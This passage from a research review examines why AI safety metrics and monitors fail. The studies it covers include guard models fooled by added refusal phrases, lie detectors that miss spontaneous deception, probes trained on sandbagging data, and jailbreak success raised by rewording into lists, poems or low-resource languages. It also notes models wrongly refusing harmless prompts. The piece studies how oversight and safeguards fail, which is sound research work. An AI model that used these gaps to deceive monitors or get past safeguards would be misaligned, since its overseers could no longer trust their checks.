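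Most refusals are harmless, so the labels may well be correct. But the training data has almost no examples of answers that contain both a refusal phrase and harmful content, so a guard could learn to classify answers as safe because they contain the phrase.

Feng and colleagues checked by comparing each guard's verdicts on harmful answers with and without an added refusal phrase. The rest of the answer stayed the same. They also tried control phrases, such as an irrelevant fact, to see whether any added text would have the same effect. The table gives the share of harmful answers for which at least one of three phrases changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful:

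| Guard model | Training data | Refusal phrases | Control phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Aegis2 has 5,200 additional, more varied safe answers, including ones that explain a danger or offer other help. Guards trained on this data were hardly more sensitive to refusal phrases than to control phrases.

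The pattern fits the guards' training data, but the guards also differ in other ways. Training the same model on both kinds of data would be a cleaner test. Still, the comparison within each guard is strong evidence that refusal phrases affect its verdicts, because the harmful content didn't change.

The shortcut also seems partly separate from the guards' ability to recognise refusals. Feng and colleagues switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the internal components they examined in seven guards. The average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before.

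### A lie detector that mostly caught instructed lies

A high AUROC can also come from an easy group of examples that makes up most of the test. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that flags possible lies during training so that a more reliable reviewer can check them. In their scenarios, a model knows a sensitive fact, such as a data breach, and a user asks a related question.

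The researchers needed a truthful and a deceptive answer to each question. Models don't lie reliably on their own, so the researchers usually added an instruction to deceive. The probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on answers from an 8B model (one with 8 billion parameters) and 0.98 on answers from a 70B model. An appendix separates the instructed lies from the spontaneous ones:

| | 8B model | 70B model |
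|---|---|---|
| Lies in the test data | 2,979 | 2,928 |
| Spontaneous lies | 271 | 122 |
| AUROC for all lies | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Paired AUROC for spontaneous lies, probe trained on the model's own answers | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Paired AUROC for spontaneous lies, probe trained on answers from other sources | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Spontaneous lies flagged | 9% | 2% |

The paired AUROC is the chance that a lie scores higher than the truthful answer to the same question. Pairing the answers prevents differences between scenarios from affecting the result. For instructed lies, the paired AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00.

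Simple arithmetic shows how the overall score could hide such a large gap. The ordinary AUROC compares every lie with the same truthful answers, so it is an average over instructed and spontaneous lies, weighted by their numbers. Consider a detector that is perfect on instructed lies and guesses on spontaneous ones:

8B: 0.909 × 1 + 0.091 × 0.5 = 0.95

70B: 0.958 × 1 + 0.042 × 0.5 = 0.98

These are almost exactly the overall scores Hollinsworth and colleagues found. A detector can therefore reach such scores while being useless on the lies nobody asked for, the ones developers most want to catch.

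### Are the missed lies just subtle?

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken. They say the spontaneous lies it misses are subtle ones that mislead by omission, euphemism or selective framing, and that several of these answers reveal the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does.

Their examples support this. In one, a religious leader asks how well a logistics system has protected donation shipments. Both answers first praise the system and then disclose the same serious security failure, so it's hard to see why one of them counts as a lie. The detector gave both a score of 0.09.

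So the labels may be part of the problem. A judge model decided which answers were deceptive, and the researchers resampled up to ten times when they didn't get both kinds of answer. A model without an instruction to deceive probably tells the truth more often, so the judge's false alarms could make up a larger share of that model's supposed lies. If so, the first view explains some of the detector's apparent failure. Human labels for the 393 spontaneous lies would help settle this.

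It's also unclear whether the detector used a shortcut on the instructed lies. It can't have relied on the instruction, because the researchers showed it only while the model was writing, but it could have relied on other differences. Deceptive answers were shorter on average (242 tokens against 291 for the 70B model), and some published examples include stage directions, such as a nervous laugh or a lowered voice.

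But the probe trained on answers from other sources also separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, so quirks of these models' own lies can't be the whole explanation. Instructed lies may simply be more blatant. In either case, we can learn little about spontaneous deception from the overall AUROC.

### Probes that rank lies backwards

If a probe has learned a shortcut, its performance should depend on whether new data has the same shortcut. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, released three datasets of honest and deceptive answers from a 70B model. The datasets cover role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

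Probes on five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, had average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 when the training and test answers came from the same dataset. Across 30 tests on a different dataset, the average was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging did worst, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. They usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones in all five models.

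These AUROCs are so far below 0.5 that reversing the scores would have raised them to about 0.73 to 0.84. The probe must therefore have picked up something related to deception in both datasets, but in opposite directions. For example, length would have this effect if lies were longer than honest answers in one dataset and shorter in the other.

Format is a plausible cause because the role-playing answers are free text and the sandbagging answers are multiple choice. Nobody has shown which feature is responsible, though, and the models might also represent deception differently in the two tasks. The small models were also processing lies written by a larger model, which they may represent differently from their own. Reversing the scores isn't practical, since developers would need labelled examples from the new setting to know when to do it.

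Transfer doesn't always fail this badly. Hollinsworth and colleagues applied lie detectors trained on another dataset to their own scenarios. The detectors worked reasonably well for Llama models, but for Qwen models they wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies.

### Does matching word counts mean that a probe uses words?

When word counts match a probe, it's tempting to conclude that the probe is an expensive word counter. This doesn't follow, because two classifiers can succeed for different reasons. Suppose one detector responds only to alarming words and another only to harmful meaning:

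| Prompt | Word detector | Meaning detector |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming words, harmful meaning | Flags | Flags |
| Plain words, harmless meaning | Passes | Passes |
| Alarming words, harmless meaning | Flags | Passes |
| Plain words, harmful meaning | Passes | Flags |

If a test contains only the first two kinds of prompt, both detectors get a perfect score, so it can't show which of them a probe resembles. The test must also include the other two kinds. When Tsatsos used prompts with alarming words in both classes, probes clearly beat word counts, although their lead was smaller on another dataset.

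Researchers could also check whether a probe and a word-count classifier make the same errors, which accuracy alone doesn't show. Suppose each gets 50 of 1,000 prompts wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will share only about two or three by chance. If they share 40, they probably rely on similar information, or some prompts are hard for any classifier. When accuracy is close to 100%, there are too few errors to compare, so harder tests are more informative.

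Researchers can also test whether a probe and word counts together predict harm in new data better than word counts alone. If they do, the probe carries information that the counts lack, much as blood-test results in the Boston hospitals often added information beyond the timing of the tests.

Failure on new data doesn't prove a shortcut either. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared detectors for malicious instructions in the text that a model processes. Neural language models did best on familiar data and on the main set of unfamiliar data, but a simple word-based detector remained competitive on a benchmark designed to be hard. Words are also evidence of meaning, so a word like "phishing" could remain a useful warning sign in many settings.

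The most direct evidence comes from changing the suspected shortcut while keeping everything else the same, as Feng and colleagues did with refusal phrases. In a related design, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compares each attack with a matched clean twin and reports a word-count baseline alongside the probes. Wang and colleagues came close to changing only the phrasing with their cleaned prompts, but they didn't report how Naive Bayes performed on those prompts. If it had raised the same false alarms as the probes, the case that both use the same shortcut would be much stronger.

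Shared shortcuts also do more to explain why surface features match safety metrics than why they beat them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, word counts came close to the probes but generally didn't beat them. A surface-feature classifier is more likely to win when researchers train it on the same kind of data as the test and compare it with a metric that isn't fitted to that data, such as an uncertainty score, because only the classifier can then learn the dataset's shortcuts.

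## Third view: the metric measures something other than the failure

A safety metric can predict failures less well than surface features do, even on a fair test with correct labels, if it measures something other than the failure. For example, a harmfulness score may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones very well but poorly predict which harmful requests the model will answer harmfully and which it will refuse.

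Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, distinguish three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity means that a score correctly ranks examples by the property it was trained to recognise, such as harmful intent.
- Outcome validity means that it correctly ranks them by the failure itself, for a particular model and judge.
- Decision validity means that a cut-off keeps working as intended, for example by still flagging about 5% of harmless prompts if that was the plan.

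Evidence for one kind of validity doesn't establish the next. A claim of outcome validity has to be about a specific model, because a prompt that gets a harmful answer from one model may get a refusal from another.

### An audit of a harmfulness score

Luo and colleagues built a score from a model's attention, the internal numbers that control how much one part of a text affects the processing of another. They inserted a short learned marker at a fixed place before the user's prompt and measured the attention from the end of the prompt to the marker. A classifier turned these measurements into a score between 0 and 1. Without a fixed place, rewording a prompt could change where the measurement is taken as well as what it measures.

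The classifier was trained on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts, with no information about how a model answered them. It had an AUROC of 0.985 on new prompts from the same dataset, so its construct validity was high.

The audit used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. Each request appeared both in plain form and reworded to get past a model's safety training. Both groups used the same five styles of rewording, so the style couldn't reveal which requests were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B answered the prompts, and the guard model Llama Guard 3 classified the answers as harmful or not.

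| | Plain | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for telling harmful requests from harmless ones | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 5% | 27% |
| AUROC for predicting which harmful requests got one | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Rewording the harmful requests made them more dangerous but gave them safer scores. Of the 100 reworded requests, 27 got a harmful answer and 73 didn't, which gives 1,971 pairs with one request of each kind. The request that got a harmful answer had the higher score in only 22% of those pairs, an AUROC of 0.22. The 95% interval runs from 0.109 to 0.343, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

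The ranking was also backwards for plain requests, so rewording didn't create the problem, although that result rests on only five harmful answers. Four other ways of reading the model's internals, including one that inserted nothing into the prompt, gave AUROCs between 0.145 and 0.248. A second judge model found only 14 harmful answers, but the score's AUROC was again 0.220.

Differences between the five styles explain part of the reversal. Styles with lower average scores tended to get more harmful answers. After Luo and colleagues removed the differences between styles, the AUROC rose to 0.333, with an interval from 0.236 to 0.444.

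### Why the ranking might run backwards

A likely explanation is that the score and the model's refusals respond to some of the same signs of harm. The most blatant requests would then get the highest scores, and the model would refuse them most reliably. Harmful answers would come mostly from requests with fewer of those signs, which would also get lower scores.

The results for other models fit this explanation. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.163 for answers from Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely complied, though only 10 of those answers were harmful. The AUROC was 0.491 for Mistral-7B, which complied with 68% of even the plain harmful requests and so produced few refusals for the scores to track.

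Luo and colleagues suggest that rewording weakens the features their score measures and separately changes whatever governs compliance. *HARC* (2026) offers some support, finding that the internal directions associated with harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B diverge most in the late layers, so a model may represent a request as harmful without refusing it. But if the score were unrelated to compliance, its AUROC should be near 0.5. Its AUROC of 0.220 implies some link between low scores and compliance.

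### How a backwards ranking can beat random blocking

Luo and colleagues also tested the score as a filter. They chose a cut-off that should flag 5% of harmless prompts, and it flagged 5.7% of a separate set. It had these effects on the reworded harmful requests:

| Model's answer without the filter | Requests | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not harmful | 73 | 31 | 42.5% |
| Harmful | 27 | 4 | 14.8% |

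The filter mostly blocked requests that would have failed anyway. It still stopped four of the 27 dangerous requests, whereas blocking requests at random with the same false-alarm rate (5.7%) would have stopped only one or two.

This is possible because the AUROC of 0.220 compares harmful requests only with each other, while the false-alarm rate depends on harmless prompts. Suppose harmless prompts typically score 0.1, harmful requests that succeed score 0.4, and harmful requests that fail score 0.8. The score ranks the harmful requests backwards, but both kinds score above the harmless prompts, so a filter can catch some of the successful ones with few false alarms.

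Random blocking looks better if it blocks as many harmful requests as the filter, 35 out of 100. It would then stop nine or ten of the dangerous ones, but it would also block 35% of harmless prompts.

The filter reduced the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23. But only 65 requests passed it, so the share of admitted requests that got a harmful answer rose from 27% to 35%. If a developer already knows that a request is harmful, a pass from this filter is a reason for more concern.

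The backwards ranking caused only some of the misses. Luo and colleagues estimate that the filter would have missed 53% of these harmful answers even without rewording, and that the ranking accounts for 24%, or about five.

### The same features with a different training target

Prompt length doesn't explain how the score works. Length accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the score, and a classifier that used only length had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.62 for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. These results don't measure how well length predicts harmful answers.

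The model's internals also contained the necessary information. Luo and colleagues trained another classifier on the same internal features, but with the model's actual answers as the target. Its AUROC was 0.930 on reworded harmful requests it hadn't seen in training, and 0.875 when the style of rewording was also new. If it had blocked as many requests as the original filter, only about 6% of the requests it let through would have got a harmful answer.

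The classifier learned more than which styles work, since its AUROC was 0.156 higher than that of a baseline given each style's success rate. But this finding depends on Llama Guard's labels, because the second judge found too few harmful answers to confirm it.

The training target also explains a victory for surface features in the same audit. On 350 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a more varied collection, 133 of which got harmful answers, the predictors performed as follows:

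| Predictor | Training target | AUROC for harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score | Harmful requests | 0.359 |
| Llama Guard, reading only the prompt | Harmful content | 0.625 |
| Weighted word counts | Harmful answers | 0.651 |
| Attention features | Harmful answers | 0.725 |

Word counts predicted the outcome much better than the original attention score, but only the word-count predictor had been trained on the outcome. When a predictor using the attention features was trained the same way, it beat word counts by about 0.08.

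Llama Guard's result shows that a harm classifier doesn't have to rank harmful answers backwards. But Llama Guard may have had an unfair advantage, because it also supplied the audit's main failure labels. Its AUROC on the reworded JailbreakBench requests was only 0.507, which is close to chance.

Decision validity failed even though the original approach still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts fairly well on WildJailbreak, with an AUROC of 0.850. A cut-off meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts caught only 3% of the harmful ones. The best cut-off with a 1% false-alarm rate would have caught 25%.

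### Safety benchmarks that partly measure capability

A similar mismatch can affect comparisons between whole models. Developers use safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to show that one model is safer than another. If a more capable model scores higher because it understands the questions better, it isn't necessarily safer.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early study of this problem. For each of 26 chat models, it combined results on 12 capability benchmarks into a single capability score, giving more weight to the benchmarks that best captured the differences between models. It then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking, using a correlation that runs from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

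| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting them | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated strongly with capability. The amount of computation used to train a model, a crude feature, had a correlation of 0.83 with TruthfulQA scores. They worry that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

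Sometimes the scoring rule causes the problem. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, has two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Accuracy here means the share of correct answers at each level of confidence. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. One that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time has a score of 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets a much better (lower) score. Across chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure that uses only the first part of the score, calibration.

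A scoring rule can rank a predictor that ignores its input above models that use theirs. R-Judge tests whether models can recognise unsafe records of an AI agent's actions, and 52.7% of its records are unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so F1 is 0.69. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that this constant answer outscored five of 21 models, all of which had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. Its AUROC would be 0.50, which is chance level.

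### When a model is too weak to be harmful

Low capability can also produce a middling safety score. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 small models with up to 4 billion parameters. On most of their benchmarks, harmful answers scored 0, safe answers scored 1, and ambiguous answers, which included gibberish and irrelevant replies, scored 0.5.

A model that produces only gibberish would average 0.5, the same as a model that refuses half of all dangerous requests and complies with the rest. Counting ambiguous answers as safe would raise the gibberish model's score to 1, and counting them as harmful would lower it to 0. The other model would score 0.5 either way.

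GPT-4o judged 55% of the answers from 16 models on HarmBench to be ambiguous. A model's rank moved by 7.4 places on average depending on how Shaik and colleagues counted those answers. On a simpler benchmark, where only 6% of answers were ambiguous, it moved by less than one place.

Shaik and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these ambiguous verdicts from surface features of the prompt, such as length and reading difficulty, and of the answer, such as length, fluency and similarity to the prompt. The classifiers had AUROCs of 0.86 on both AirBench and HarmBench, but only 0.66 on SALAD-Bench. They also worked on models that weren't in the training data.

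The classifiers predicted when the judge would fail to give a clear verdict, which is different from predicting harm. Shaik and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks mix up capability and safety. Answer quality is better evidence for this than model size, since parameter count correlated only weakly with ambiguity (−0.27) and hardly at all with the average safety score (0.10).

A proposed diagnostic multiplies the average score by the share of unambiguous answers. This shows how much of the score depends on those answers, but it gives 0 both to a model that outputs gibberish and to one that complies with every dangerous request.

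Counting inability as a separate outcome avoids this problem. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents that operate phones, at moments when the next tap could cause harm. For example, an agent trying to download a song might reach a payment page. It could ask the user first (safe), pay without permission (unsafe) or do nothing useful (unable).

One agent, AutoGLM 9B, avoided harm in 90.5% of cases but took the safe action in only 19.0%. In the remaining 71.5%, it avoided harm without doing anything useful. Across the eight agents, general skill with phones correlated at 0.91 with taking any relevant action, but at only 0.24 with choosing the safe action when they acted. The gap is large, though eight agents are too few for precise estimates.

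### Does a correlation with capability discredit a benchmark?

Capability can make a model safer in some respects. If a model that knows more repeats fewer misconceptions, a good test of truthfulness should correlate with capability. The correlation would undermine a developer's claim that safety work improved the score, but the model might still be more truthful.

The correlation may also have another cause. A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the *Safetywashing* study, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. A co-author of both the post and the study agreed that the correlations don't show a causal connection and may change with the choice of models.

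Capability doesn't guarantee every kind of safety. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, which seemed to depend mostly on how much effort developers had put into safeguards.

A low correlation with capability doesn't validate a benchmark either, since random scores would also have one. Checking whether a benchmark agrees with other tests of the same property is more informative. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

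One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that we can't tell. A model could choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues suggest that this may explain their result. But in 2024, Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did somewhat worse on BBQ's unanswerable questions (a correlation of −0.37) and much better on its answerable ones (0.77). BBQ's link with reasoning may therefore come mainly from the answerable questions, although Ren and colleagues tested older models.

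Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's format, such as multiple choice or grading by a judge model, was a better predictor than its subject of which benchmarks agreed. But a concept like bias may have several parts that aren't correlated, so disagreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove that they are bad.

Another approach is to test whether a benchmark predicts unsafe behaviour among models of similar capability. Wang, Han and colleagues adjusted for scores on two knowledge tests and found that AgentHarm, which measures how far agents carry out harmful tasks, still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test. Capability itself correlated with that resistance at only 0.08. The study covered just 19 models, and the interval around the 0.72 correlation ran from 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test also measure much the same behaviour, so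 their agreement doesn't show that AgentHarm predicts other kinds of failure.

Adjusting for capability can also remove too much. If greater knowledge makes a model more truthful, comparing only equally knowledgeable models hides that improvement, much as adjusting for birthweight can hide harm from smoking during pregnancy. The adjusted comparison suits a developer who wants to know what a safety technique added, but someone choosing the model least likely to state a falsehood needs the unadjusted one.

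## Fourth view: the surface feature changes what the model does

A surface feature can also predict failures because it helps to cause them. A model may comply more often with a dangerous request that asks for a list than with one that asks for a paragraph, even though the format doesn't change how dangerous the request is. On this view, models learn such tendencies in training, and the feature's success as a predictor is evidence of a real weakness in the model.

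### Spurious in the data, causal in the model

Researchers call a correlation spurious when it holds in a dataset but has nothing to do with the task. Suppose nearly all the requests for lists in a model's training data were harmless, and training rewarded the model for answering them. Asking for a list doesn't make a request harmless, so the correlation between the two is spurious. But if the model learned to treat list requests as safe to answer, asking for a list will change how it responds to a dangerous request.

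The hour of a blood test could work the same way. If a hospital trained software on its records to decide whom to admit, the software might learn to rely on the hour. Moving a test from 4 pm to 4 am could then change who got a bed, although nobody's health had changed.

Learned habits like these could make a surface feature predict failures better than a good safety metric does. A score that perfectly measures harmful intent is the same for a dangerous request with or without the list format, so it can't predict which version the model will refuse, but the format can.

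### Rewriting a prompt as an experiment

If a feature really affects the model, changing only that feature should change how often the model fails. Researchers can test this by rewriting each request without changing its meaning:

effect = average over requests of (failure rate with the feature − failure rate without it)

This compares versions of the same request, so differences in topic or difficulty between requests can't explain the result. In the earlier example with 2,000 tasks, difficulty caused both long prompts and failures, so this comparison would show that prompt length had no effect.

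The method assumes that the rewriting changes nothing else that matters, which is hard to ensure. A language model asked to make a text more cheerful may also correct its spelling. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in reward models, which score answers during training. It rewrites each text twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back. It then compares the two rewritten texts, so side effects that both share should cancel out.

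The grader also has to treat both versions alike, or biased labels could look like a change in behaviour.

### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a spurious correlation to see whether models would learn it. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a city is in, and gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern, which is a sequence of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. They then trained three sizes of the OLMo-2 model on 21,606 of these sentences.

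In the test, the models had to complete facts in sentences that used either the usual pattern for that type of fact or a pattern from another type. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had these accuracies:

| Wording of the test sentence | Usual pattern | Pattern from another type of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Words with the opposite meaning | 93% | 56% |
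| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

Accuracy fell by more than half when a fact appeared in a sentence pattern that it had not been paired with in training. The link between facts and patterns can only have come from training, so this is strong evidence that models can learn to depend on a sentence's form.

The evidence that form overrides meaning is more mixed. Replacing words with their opposites hardly affected accuracy, but replacing them with random words reduced it to 13%, even though the pattern was the same. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but this is not typical of these results. The model seems to need a sentence that is at least roughly familiar.

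Shaib and colleagues found similar gaps in models they had not trained themselves. When GPT-4o judged the sentiment of short texts, its accuracy on synonym versions was 69% for familiar patterns and 36% for unfamiliar ones. But they classed a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it and unfamiliar otherwise, so some gap would appear whatever caused the original errors. They also call the GPT-4o results speculative, because they don't know whether its training included the relevant data.

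Sentence patterns affected refusals too. OLMo-2-7B refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests in their original form. Adding text in the style of one unrelated type of task reduced this to as little as 2.5%. Text in the style of another type raised refusals in eight of ten variations, to as much as 78.5%. The effect may depend on how training paired each style with answers or refusals. A lower refusal rate doesn't mean that all the extra answers were harmful.

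### Requests for lists and poems

Many requests in standard safety tests combine a harmful subject with an instruction about style. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the style contributes to the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that succeed. It defines "ASR inflation" as the rise in ASR when a request includes a style instruction irrelevant to its harmful intent.

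The study used GPT-4o to reduce 2,134 requests from seven benchmarks to their core subject, keeping only words from the original, and then gave both versions to 36 models. The full requests succeeded more often than the reduced ones in 32 of the models. The gap was largest in the Mistral family and smallest in Gemma and Llama, where the reduced requests sometimes succeeded more often. It did not correlate significantly with a model's size or release date.

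This comparison may exaggerate the effect of style. Shortening "create a list of healthy snacks" to "healthy snacks" removes the request, so the two versions don't mean quite the same thing. This is less of a concern because a separate test, using style instructions the researchers added, also showed a rise.

Their training experiments are stronger evidence because they control what the model learns. They further trained (fine-tuned) Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, written as requests for either lists or poems. Unsafe answers rose sharply when the harmful test requests used the same style as the training data. Mixing in training instructions with no style reduced the rise.

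Xiao and colleagues' proposed defence, SafeStyle, adds 50 examples of safe responses to harmful requests, written in the same style as the rest of the training data. The next table shows how fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless instructions in one style changed the share of harmful requests in that style that succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

| Style | No safety examples | Safety examples in ordinary styles | SafeStyle |
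|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Across three models, success rates rose in 17 of 18 combinations of model and style without safety examples, and fell in all 18 with SafeStyle. Ordinary safety examples were nearly enough for lists but much less effective for poems. If fine-tuning had simply made the models forget their safety training, the style of the safety examples should have mattered less.

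The same kind of learning can make a model too cautious. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines the wording left in harmful training requests once the explicitly harmful parts are removed. In the model's internal representations, the harmless requests it wrongly refused were closer to this leftover wording than those it accepted were.

### Wording, chance and harmless prompts

A model may respond differently to the same prompt by chance, so researchers need to know how often that happens before they credit a change to rewording. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* includes such a check. The study compares five forms of 370 harmful requests, with these shares of unsafe answers:

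| Model | Original English | Paraphrase | Chinese translation | Mixed Chinese and English | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% |

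To measure random variation, the researchers sent the original wording to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times, with the models' deliberate randomness switched off. The text of DeepSeek's answers nearly always varied, but no request went from a safe answer to an unsafe one. By comparison, 5.4% to 13.0% of requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in their original wording but an unsafe one in at least one reworded version.

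The floor rules out chance, but it doesn't show that models rely on any particular style. Some requests may be so borderline that any edit, even an extra comma, would change whether the model refuses. Measuring how often trivial edits do this would provide a stricter floor.

The researchers also reworded 250 harmless prompts. For 6% to 18% of them, the models answered the original but refused a reworded version, so rewording turned some answers into refusals as well as some refusals into answers. The two sets of prompts cover different topics, so their rates aren't strictly comparable.

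No type of rewording was reliably the most dangerous. Only six of 20 comparisons with the original form were statistically significant, and five of those showed fewer unsafe answers. The sixth was Chinese translation for GPT-4o-mini, where the answers to 24 requests became unsafe and the answers to two became safe. DeepSeek's answers to indirect questions look much safer, but part of the improvement may be because the requests were milder. A judge model found that only 82% of the indirect questions kept the original intent, compared with 92% to 94% for the other rewordings.

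A feature can therefore affect behaviour without being a good predictor. If someone pooled the English and Chinese versions of these requests and flagged all the Chinese ones, the flag would have an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.41 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, based on the rates in the table. The same feature would indicate higher risk for GPT-4o-mini and lower risk for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Languages with little training data

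A request's language can be a much stronger predictor of failure when the model has seen little text in that language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of a large collection of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten most common languages and 43.9% in the six least common, which included Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba.

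In a test with equal numbers of harmful requests from these two groups, flagging every request in a less common language would predict which requests the models don't refuse with an AUROC of about 0.74.

Aziz and colleagues then examined whether the models failed to recognise harm in these languages or recognised it without refusing. For each model, they took the average activations for harmful prompts in the common languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference defines a direction inside the model, and a prompt's harmfulness score is how far its activations lie along it.

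In most of the less common languages, this score still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85. But the harmful prompts' scores were lower overall, so fewer reached the level at which the models usually refuse.

The researchers also changed the activations directly. Removing the direction greatly reduced refusals in the common languages, and adding a larger amount of it restored many refusals in the others. This supports the view that requests in those other languages produce a weaker internal signal of harm, which leads to fewer refusals. The weaker signal isn't the whole explanation, because the models still answered some harmful requests after the direction was added.

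A prompt's language can also have different effects at different steps of a model's work. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studied ten models that could open a web page before answering a harmful request. It separately varied the language of the request, the page and the required answer.

The models opened the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% when the requests were switched to one of six other languages. Four proprietary models opened it for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. A general tendency to open more pages therefore doesn't explain the increase. Translating only the page did not consistently make answers more harmful.

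After opening the page, the four smallest models gave fewer harmful answers in the less common languages than in English, but this doesn't mean they were safer. Nawal and colleagues checked a sample of the non-harmful answers these models gave when they had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% blamed language difficulties or were unusable.

### Question format and surrounding software

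Large differences between formats don't always reflect the model's behaviour. In Gringras (2026), *Safety Under Scaffolding*, five models answered matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. They resisted the user's stated opinion in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended ones. Their score on BBQ, the test of social bias, rose from 94.3% in multiple-choice form to 99.2% in open-ended form.

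A program read the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model graded the open-ended ones. Gringras attributes the gaps to measurement, not to a change in the models' underlying safety. The experiment can't establish this, though, because the format and the grading changed together. People could grade a sample of answers in both formats to help separate the two effects.

The study also tested scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. One type, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and combines the answers. It lowered the average safety score of six models by 7.3 percentage points. Two other scaffolds lowered it by only 0.8 points each.

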